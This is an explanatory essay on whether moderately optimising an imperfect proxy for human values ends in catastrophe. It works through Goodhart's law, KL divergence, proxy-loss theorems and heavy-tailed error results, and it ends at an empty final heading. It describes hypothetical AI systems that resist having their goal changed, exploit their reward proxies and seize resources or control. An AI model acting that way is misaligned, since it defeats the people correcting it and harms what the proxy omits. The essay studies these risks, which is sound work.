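# Does moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy for human values still end in catastrophe?

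## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues a trivial goal with enormous skill and destroys everything else along the way. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose single top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. It would do this without malice, because its goal doesn't include human lives and the matter that sustains them could be used for paperclips.

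People have interpreted the paperclip story in two ways. According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many people understood it as a warning about instructions, in which an AI is told to make paperclips and does so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom the entry credits with first mentioning the idea, has since said he had a different failure in mind, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. In both cases, the AI pursues something other than what people value.

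The natural objection is that nobody builds AI like this. Developers train language models to imitate human writing and then tune them on human judgements of quality. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops such models, called it a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers find models far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations that come from their training text. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, likewise saw no sign that language models maximise anything. But they cautioned that reasoning models go through a further phase of training, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems. That phase resembles the training of game-playing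 programs with strange, inhuman strategies, and it may make these models more like maximisers. Amodei still expects some of the odd behaviours that training produces to be coherent, persistent and destructive, whether or not they fit a simple explanation.

The objection claims both that the AI's goal is richer than a paperclip count and that the AI doesn't push that goal to its limit. Yudkowsky answers the first claim by saying that a superintelligence with a hundred goals produces exactly the same results as a superintelligence with one (a commenter quotes the passage beneath *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong response to Amodei's essay). But he assumes that the superintelligence still maximises, so his answer doesn't cover an AI that optimises only moderately, for a goal that approximates human values fairly well but gets some of them wrong. Such an AI might lead to the same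 catastrophe, a milder failure, or a world that most people would be glad to have.

### The basic terms

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a school that wants children to learn the material but can observe only their grades. Learning is the *true objective* here, which means what people value, written as a function that scores outcomes. For a powerful AI, the true objective would have to cover everything people care about, and nobody can write that down in full. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that high-level human goals are hard to express in precise mathematics, so whatever a developer specifies is only a stand-in for what the developer intends.

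The grades stand for the *proxy objective*, or *proxy*, which is the measurable function that the AI receives or learns and that approximates the true objective. An *unmentioned feature* is something the true objective depends on and the proxy ignores. In the school, curiosity might be one. An *exploit* is an option that scores high on the proxy and low on the true objective, such as leaking the exam paper.

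The *base distribution* is the ordinary behaviour from which optimisation departs. For the school, it is the ordinary lessons, some homework and a little revision before tests that pupils would have before anyone worries about grades. For a language model, it is usually the range of outputs the model gives before anyone tunes it for a high score. *Optimisation strength* is how far an agent's choices shift from the base distribution towards high proxy scores. A head teacher who rebuilds the whole school year around the exam applies far more optimisation than one who picks the better of two ordinary lesson plans.

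A *maximiser* takes the available option with the highest expected proxy score, so it leaks the exam if that raises expected grades the most. A *moderate optimiser*, which some writers call a mild or soft optimiser, is an agent meant to improve the proxy score without seeking the highest one attainable. It might pick at random from the best tenth of ordinary lesson plans, roughly as a *quantilizer* does, or accept the first plan that reaches a set score, as a *satisficer* does.

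Moderation in this sense is separate from intelligence, since an agent of any intelligence could optimise mildly or try as hard as it can. It is also separate from the size of the target. Salib and Goldstein retell a version of the thought experiment in which the AI must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be fully certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. Although the target was small, the AI was still maximising the probability of having met it.

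### Measuring optimisation strength

To compare degrees of optimisation, researchers need a number, and the common choice is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it in the standard way:

D(q‖p) = average over outputs y drawn from q of log( q(y) / p(y) )

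Here p is the base distribution and q is the distribution after optimisation. For each output, we divide its probability under q by its probability under p and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms over outputs drawn from q. The result is zero if optimisation has changed nothing. It is measured in nats if we use natural logarithms and in bits if we use logarithms to base 2.

*Best-of-n* selection shows the measure at work. The system generates n candidates from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate its KL divergence as

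KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the ranks of the candidates. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given output. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so values near 1 are more likely. The average of the logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

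With ten candidates, the formula gives 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4 nats. The winner is, on average, at about the 91st percentile of ordinary outputs, and no output becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Because of the logarithm, KL divergence grows slowly as the number of candidates rises. Gao and colleagues give about 6 nats for a thousand candidates and about 10 for 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound can be loose when the base distribution has little variety, because this limits how far selection can shift it. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many candidates the model generates, selection can at most make the good output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising with the number of candidates.

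Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns reward, produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without changing its score, and a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour while barely raising the KL divergence. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a system is a moderate optimiser, unless one also knows how its developers trained it.

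### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. In AI research, *Goodhart's law* means that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal it stands for once somebody optimises the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

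*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy is noisy, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in that score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Its players will probably be better than average but not as good as their height suggests.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues describe a proxy that learns from examples in which longer answers are better, and then keeps rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

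*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant note that carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. Similarly, altering students' marks does not improve their learning.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy. The usual example, probably a legend, is that the colonial government in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

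All four matter more as optimisation grows stronger, but to very different degrees. With an inexact measure, regressional Goodhart is present from the start and no amount of care removes it. Taken alone, though, it only disappoints. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point on the proxy then brings a fixed fraction of a point on the true objective, namely the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. More optimisation always helps in this model; it just helps less than the proxy indicates. (The calculation doesn't cover heavy-tailed error, in which extreme gaps between proxy and true objective are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.)

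Extremal and adversarial Goodhart depend most on optimisation strength. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation power rises. If that is right, a moderate optimiser would mostly face the mechanisms that cause disappointment and would avoid those that cause collapse. But weak optimisation may give no sign of a coming extremal failure, and adversarial manipulation is even harder to observe, so good results at low strength are poor evidence about higher strength. When Gao and colleagues optimised their models hard enough for the true score to fall, they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to carry it out.

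### Three results that people call catastrophe

People arguing about imperfect proxies often conflate three bad results. To distinguish them, suppose that today's world scores 100 on the true objective and the best attainable future scores 10,000.

In a *proxy-dominated outcome*, the world's resources serve the proxy almost exclusively, and the features the proxy leaves out are near their minimum. The paperclip universe is one example. The Alignment Forum entry gives another, from Yudkowsky, in which an AI uses smiles as a proxy for happiness and tiles the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. If the omitted features include human survival, such a world scores near zero.

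A world is worse than today's if it scores below 100, and such a world need not be proxy-dominated. For example, people could be richer and healthier than we are but have lost most of their privacy and their say in government. On some accounts of what people value, that world would score 80, a serious loss but nothing like the paperclip universe.

If the present world scores 100 and the best possible world scores 10,000, a world that merely falls short of the best could score 3,000. That is 70 per cent below the best possible score, but thirty times the present one.

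So answering "yes" to one question doesn't imply "yes" to the others. According to the Alignment Forum entry, seemingly small deviations from human values could lose most of the value, measured against the potential of the future. This is a version of the claim known as value fragility. On the invented scale, losing 95 per cent of the best attainable future would leave a score of 500, which is still five times today's. Defenders of value fragility generally have far larger losses in mind, but the size of the loss then needs a separate argument.

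Besides the paperclips, Bostrom mentions a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. It could fall on either side of 100, depending on what has been lost.

*Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls. A system can over-optimise and still leave everyone better off than when it started, for example by raising the true score from 100 to 400 and then letting it fall to 300.

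### Strength, complexity and distance

Whether an imperfect proxy leads to any of these results depends jointly on how strongly the AI optimises, how complex its objective is, and how much that objective differs from what people value. Even strong optimisation would do no harm if the objective matched what people value, because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, none of the Goodhart problems would come up if a system optimised directly for what people want. A flawed objective would also do no harm if the AI did not optimise at all, since it would behave just as the base distribution does and the errors in its proxy would never affect a choice.

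A proxy can be complex without being close to the true objective. It can have a thousand terms and still omit the one that matters, and adding terms brings it closer only if they are the right terms with roughly the right weights.

No single number captures the distance between a proxy and human values, because a proxy can be accurate about ordinary outcomes and badly wrong about rare ones. Which errors matter depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose that one in a million outputs from the base distribution is an exploit, and that the proxy ranks it above everything else. With the same proxy, best-of-10 selection picks an exploit about once in a hundred thousand tries, while best-of-a-million selection, at just under 13 nats, picks one 63 per cent of the time.

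## Why would optimising an incomplete objective remove what it leaves out?

Optimising an incomplete proxy can do damage even if the agent never finds a rare exploit. Suppose the proxy accurately measures something people value but leaves out other things they value. If all of these draw on the same limited resources, the agent can raise its score by taking resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables will often set the others to extreme values. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

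Russell's "often" leaves open when this happens and how bad the result is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) answers both questions precisely for a simple model.

### The model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as health, leisure or clean air. The true objective depends on the whole list, and more of any feature makes the world better if nothing else changes. There is a fixed amount of resources, and increasing any feature uses more of them. Once the agent has used them all, it can't increase one feature without reducing another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

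The proxy score depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the score approaches its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the steps the agent takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell optimised this proxy, true value rose at first, levelled off and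 then fell below where it had started. The same thing happened whichever two features they chose for the proxy.

The best use of the budget gives each of the four features a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, maximising it gives those two about 7.1 each and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.1.

### Why unmentioned features end at their floors

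The central result, which we can call the floor theorem, is that if the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. The proof is short. Suppose the agent has reached the highest attainable proxy score while some unmentioned feature k is still above its floor. Now lower k slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on k, but the state costs less than before. The agent can spend the savings on a small increase in some feature j that the proxy does count. In symbols, it moves from state s to

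s′ = s − ε·(one unit of k) + δ·(one unit of j)

where ε and δ are small positive numbers. The new state is within the budget and has a higher proxy score. So the old state did not have the highest attainable score, which contradicts what we supposed.

This proof doesn't use the true objective, so it holds whether people would barely notice the loss of k or would die of it. The agent needs no reason to remove k other than the resources k uses.

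In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Sven Neth points out that the proof also covers a proxy made of things that people don't value at all but that usually accompany what they do value, because it requires only that the proxy increase with its own features. Suppose people care only about health and the proxy counts only steps. Healthy people may well walk more, but if health and steps compete for resources, an agent that maximises steps will drive health to its minimum. On this account, the correlation disappears under optimisation because the agent diverts resources from health to steps.

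The floor theorem alone doesn't show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". If the unmentioned features matter little, driving them to their floors could be the right thing to do. The theorem implies catastrophe only with a further premise about what people value.

### A world with two features

Neth's own example has just two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true objective is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The constraint is

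2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x and y both at least 0

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires, so a large amount of any one feature requires a great deal of resources. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where it is worth 6 and uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The table shows an agent raising x and leaving y alone until it needs the resources. Neth gives the starting point and the end point, and we calculated the points in between.

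| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19 (if beauty could fall further) |

The first 0.58 units of happiness don't reduce beauty, because the agent is using spare resources. They raise the world's value to 6.58, almost the best possible. After that, each further gain in happiness uses up more beauty than the last. At x = 4, the world's value is back to 6. The last quarter of a unit of happiness uses up two units of beauty, and the world's value ends at 4.25, well below where it started.

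Whether the world ends up worse than it began depends on where it starts. At (2, 2) the true value is 4 and there is a lot of spare capacity, so the agent can raise x to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes the true value to 6. It then follows the same path down to 4.25. That fall is over-optimisation, but the world still ends slightly better than it began, even though the agent maximised the proxy completely and drove beauty to zero.

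### When is the loss unlimited?

In Neth's example, the damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. Suppose it could fall to −10, with negative numbers standing for ugliness. A maximiser would take it there, even though by our arithmetic the extra ten units of ugliness would add only 0.07 units of happiness. The world would then be worth about −5.7, or about −996 if beauty could fall to −1,000.

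Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this, and it is their stronger claim. Choose any level of true value, however low, and any incomplete proxy. If the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough, full optimisation of the proxy ends with true value at or below the chosen level. They prove that this holds exactly when the true objective and the constraint together meet a condition that Neth names Compactness:

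For every number u, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least u is compact.

A set of points is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. The condition does not include the floors. Roughly, it means that changing the world far enough in any single direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.

The proof that the condition produces unlimited loss starts with the set of feasible states worth at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an unmentioned feature a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, as in the proof of the floor theorem. The resulting state scores higher than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising its score will therefore leave the set for good. The agent can lower the unmentioned feature only if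 that feature is still above its floor, which is why the theorem requires a low floor.

Compactness tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in what they call *sensitivity*, the gain in true value from spending slightly more of the budget on a feature. If sensitivity falls towards zero as a feature grows, then Compactness holds, given some technical conditions. Moving more resources into the proxy's features eventually adds almost no true value, while taking them from other features loses more and more.

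Without diminishing returns, the conclusion can fail. Neth describes a world in which x + y can be at most 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of resources always does twice as much good when spent on y as on x. Maximising y drives x to its floor, as the floor theorem predicts, but this also maximises the true objective.

The recommender example doesn't quite fit the theorem either. Its constraint adds up squares, and the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. A maximiser would stop at zero however low the floor was. Two of the system's four features still end at zero, but the loss has a limit.

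### Neth's objections

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong. The theorem shows that the result would be terrible if some floor were low enough, but real floors may not be that low. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, yet full optimisation improves it.

He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. Suppose no world can score below zero. If u is below zero, every state that the available resources allow is worth at least u. The set of these states is unbounded, because the condition ignores the floors and the resources always allow a state with less of everything, so Compactness fails. Yet it seems reasonable to think there's a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth adds that unbounded scales of value cause well-known problems for decisions under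 uncertainty.

He demonstrates the point by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, so the proxy still leads from (3, 3) to a worse world. But Compactness no longer holds, so the theorem about unlimited loss no longer applies. By our arithmetic, value now falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986 at the proxy's maximum. The ranking alone shows that the end is worse than the start, but whether the loss is a catastrophe or a disappointment depends on how much worse, which can't be determined mathematically.

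### Balance conditions and proxy loss

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that do not rely on unbounded losses. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state that is best on the true objective, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Together with the floor theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best attainable world. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would rarely leave all the others with nothing.

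Minimal Balance rules out a perfect outcome, but it doesn't determine whether people would be better off leaving the agent switched off. It holds in the two-feature world from any starting point, including (2, 2), where full optimisation does some good.

*Actual Balance* holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's world. If so, fully optimising the proxy makes things worse than they are now. In Neth's example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), worth 6, and fails if it starts at (2, 2), worth 4. The condition requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, so someone can accept it without believing that value comes in measurable amounts.

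Neth gives the example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them. But if its papers lost all significance, no number of them would make up for that, and the department would do better to carry on as before.

The Actual Balance condition is almost the conclusion itself, since the floor theorem supplies the only other step. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition holds for a particular proxy and world. The condition is very plausible if the proxy leaves out human survival or freedom, but not if it leaves out one minor pleasure among thousands.

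Neth measures how bad the result is with two kinds of proxy loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best attainable world minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of today's world minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. In the two-feature example, ideal proxy loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2).

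The ideal loss is useful for deciding how much effort to put into a better objective. The effort is worthwhile if finding and maximising the true objective would use up less value than the ideal loss. Actual loss is the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the proxy or do nothing.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The floor theorem depends most on strict trade-offs, meaning that reducing any unmentioned feature frees something the agent can use. Many features compete with the proxy this way, but some support it. Tired pupils do badly in exams, so even a head teacher who cares only about grades wouldn't cut their sleep below the point where grades start to fall. This protection lasts only as long as the agent has no substitute. A paperclip maximiser with its own machines, for example, has no use for rested workers.

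A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, thought a different assumption was unjustified, namely that the true objective is continuous and rises with every feature. People can certainly have too much of some things, but the floor theorem still holds because its proof uses the shape of the proxy and of the costs, not the shape of the true objective.

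Whether optimising an incomplete proxy leaves the world worse than it began depends partly on whether resources are fixed. Suppose the budget in Neth's example grew from 20 to 200. A maximiser of happiness would still drive beauty to zero, but it would raise happiness to 7.6, so a world that started at (3, 3) would end up better than it began. By our arithmetic, this is true of any budget above 65. The value of the best attainable world would also rise, to 13.3, and the ideal loss would more than double. If advanced AI greatly expands what people can produce, an incomplete proxy could waste most of the future's potential and still leave a better world than today's.

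That conclusion depends on adding the features together, so that enough happiness makes up for the absence of beauty. If the true objective were x multiplied by y, a world without beauty would be worth nothing, however large the budget. People who disagree about whether an incomplete objective would be catastrophic often disagree about whether abundance elsewhere could make up for the missing features.

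The model also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the agent alone shapes the world. The theorems no longer apply if people revise the proxy as they go or halt the agent when things get worse, as in what Neth calls "chill optimization". They may also not apply if other people and institutions push back hard enough to keep the features the proxy leaves out above their minimum levels, though Neth thinks relying on this is unwise.

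### What the theorems leave open about moderate optimisation

All of these results concern the end of the process, when the proxy score is as high as it can go. As Neth emphasises, they don't show how quickly the world gets there, and we can't work that out without further assumptions about the route. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every feature but give them the wrong weights. Its results also hold only in the limit of optimising power.

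Stopping before the limit, as a moderate optimiser does, makes a large difference in Neth's example. The agent that starts from (3, 3) can raise happiness by at most 1.25 units. If it followed the route in the table and stopped at 80 per cent of that gain, the world would be exactly as good as before. Stopping anywhere earlier would leave the world better off, and stopping at 47 per cent would raise its value to 6.58. Most of the harm comes in the last fifth of the possible gain, because the trade is worst there.

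But an agent could take a different route. The points (3.5, 3) and (3.5, 0) have the same proxy score, but the first is worth 6.5 and the second only 3.5. A careless moderate optimiser that ended at (3.5, 0) would do more harm than a maximiser, which would have produced 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, without restrictions on the route, no amount of optimisation is safe. In the worst case the agent destroys a huge amount of something else for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

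They call this result unsatisfying and then consider an *efficient* agent, which changes no feature more than its proxy score requires. An efficient recommender might reduce diversity to raise revenue, but would never reduce it without that gain. They prove that moderate optimisation by such an agent can be reliably good, provided that the designers build the proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity in the current state and value those features as the true objective does. Every gain on the proxy within some region around the starting point is then also a gain in true value.

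The two-feature world illustrates this if it starts at (2, 4), which uses the entire budget and is worth 6. Resources spent on happiness there do four times as much good as resources spent on beauty, so happiness is the right proxy. As the agent trades beauty for happiness, true value rises to its maximum of 6.64 at x = 3.32, then falls back to 6 when x reaches 4, twice its starting value. These figures are again our own arithmetic. But the guarantee applies only near the start, and the theorem doesn't specify how large the safe region is. Designers would also have to know which features currently matter most, which may be hard if they can't measure some of them.

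An agent might also be moderate by aiming for an ordinary value of the proxy instead of a high one. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions Russell's warning on these grounds. Taking over the world becomes attractive to an AI that must make as many widgets as possible, but if it must make only 15, and an efficient factory makes 15, it has much less reason to disturb anything else. The floor theorem doesn't cover this case, because the score no longer rises with every extra widget. In Neth's world, an agent told to set happiness at 3.5 could leave beauty anywhere from 0 to 3.1, since it has no incentive to either destroy or preserve it. However, the post also argues that random events bring the danger back, because the AI can then gain by controlling its surroundings to keep output from varying.

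*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason not to judge moderate optimisation by the results of extreme optimisation. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the designers convey an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But the paper also proves that, however little information they convey, some proxy leads to better results than the present ones if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. Because the proof establishes only that such a proxy exists, designers would still have to find it and work out how tight the constraint must be.

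## How much optimisation can an imperfect proxy stand?

To see what happens before the proxy reaches its maximum, researchers use a simpler model that leaves out resources and features. Each option has a true value V, and the proxy score U adds an error X to it:

U = V + X

In this model, optimising means keeping only the options that score above some threshold on the proxy, and a higher threshold means stronger optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's error is independent of the true value, the effect of raising the threshold on the average true value of the remaining options depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

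### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. A normal distribution is light-tailed, so its tail thins out quickly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are more than five above it. A power law is heavy-tailed. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, for example, one in eight of the values above any level is also above twice that level. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

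Suppose an option has a proxy score of 8, which is the sum of its true value and an error. The true value and the error could both be 4, or the true value could be 0 and the error 8. If both quantities follow a standard normal distribution, the even split is about nine million times as likely, because one error of eight standard deviations is much rarer than two deviations of four. Options with high scores therefore tend to have high true value as well. If both quantities instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the uneven split is about three times as likely as the even one. A very high score then usually comes from a single extreme component, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error.

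Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value ends up where it was before selection. The exact conditions in both theorems are slightly stricter than "light" and "heavy".

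The heavy-tailed result, called "catastrophic Goodhart", is a return to the starting level, which is a catastrophe only if that level is bad. If the base distribution is ordinary human behaviour, the selected options are about as good as ordinary behaviour, and the optimisation was wasted effort. The result would be much worse if the base distribution were a random sample of the plans a very powerful system could carry out, since many of those plans might do great damage.

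El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same model and asked whether proxy and true value remain correlated among the highest scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. The table shows how the average true value behaves in the cases they worked out, all with independent errors.

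| True value | Error | Average true value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Power law | Power law, lighter tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law, much heavier tail | Rises, then falls |

The flat stretch in the exponential case occurs because an exponential error that exceeds a given value exceeds it by the same amount on average, whatever that value is. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold therefore selects larger errors but leaves the mix of true values unchanged.

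If the proxy's errors follow a power law, an error's expected excess over a given level grows with that level. An option of low true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so if it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores among the options that pass therefore go to the worse ones, and tightening the selection further discards better options.

These results give a rough idea of how accurate a proxy has to be. For a bounded true value with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) or so of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value across all options. That is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

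But the rule does not hold for other distributions. In an example where true value also follows a power law, following the rule would have meant stopping at about the top 1 in 250, but harm began only at around 1 in 4 million. For a bounded true value with log-normal errors, their computer calculations indicated that true value may rise, fall and then rise again, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

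### Errors that depend on the true value

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, and there is good reason to doubt this. Suppose an expert rates research proposals. The expert's mistakes on ordinary proposals may be much like random noise. But a proposal written to manipulate the expert will get a high rating because of the same feature that makes it bad, so the error depends on the kind of proposal being rated.

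Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. They looked first at true values and errors that jointly follow a normal distribution. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be low when the true value is high. At high thresholds, each extra point on the proxy then brings

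(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value. When c is zero, this is the fixed fraction from the simple noise model, a/(a + b). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error does, which guarantees that the result is positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the proxy loses a quarter of a point of true value. However, in that case the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among ordinary options too, so a designer who checked a sample of them would notice. As long as everything is jointly normal, ordinary options are a reliable guide to extreme ones.

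Outside the normal case they are not. In their other example, the true value is never below zero and averages 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls towards zero, the lowest possible level. Strong selection therefore leaves things worse than they began, with close to the worst options available. Surprisingly, the fall is faster if the error has a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average true value a hundredfold with one setting of the tail, and can cut it ten-thousandfold with a lighter one. The result therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the tail of the error.

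The loss can even be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so by the usual tests the proxy is unbiased and equally accurate everywhere. But the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options, so the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection tightens.

It is also hard to say which weaker assumption could replace independence. Kwa and colleagues report that conditions which seem intuitively sufficient often are not. For example, suppose the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal and independent with a standard deviation of 2. Each extra point on the proxy then adds a fifth of a point of true value on average, however high the score. Removing all error from options whose true value is above 1 or below −1 improves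 the proxy, but by our calculation the average true value of the selected options then levels off at 1. This happens because an excellent option can now reach a very high score only if its true value is equally high, which is far rarer than a mediocre option reaching that score through a large error.

Nobody can directly measure the tail of the gap between a proxy and human values, since that would require a way to score the true objective. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the scores from two openly available *reward models*. A reward model is a language model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and its score is a common proxy for tuning chatbots. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, with one ambiguous result, on text from a chatbot and on tens of thousands of strings of random word fragments.

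They also ran a search for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary text, and the chatbot had practically no chance of ever producing it. They take this as evidence that the errors in these reward models are light-tailed, but they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and they expect that future reward models might have heavy tails. (If they do, a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, could fail, because rare outputs with enormous scores can raise the average score while hardly changing the distribution.)

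*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from this mathematics. It argues that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. This is a reason to expect large errors somewhere, but not evidence of how common they are or whether they occur mostly in bad options. The paper acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They do not show how often real proxies behave like the harmful cases.

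### An example with rare exploits

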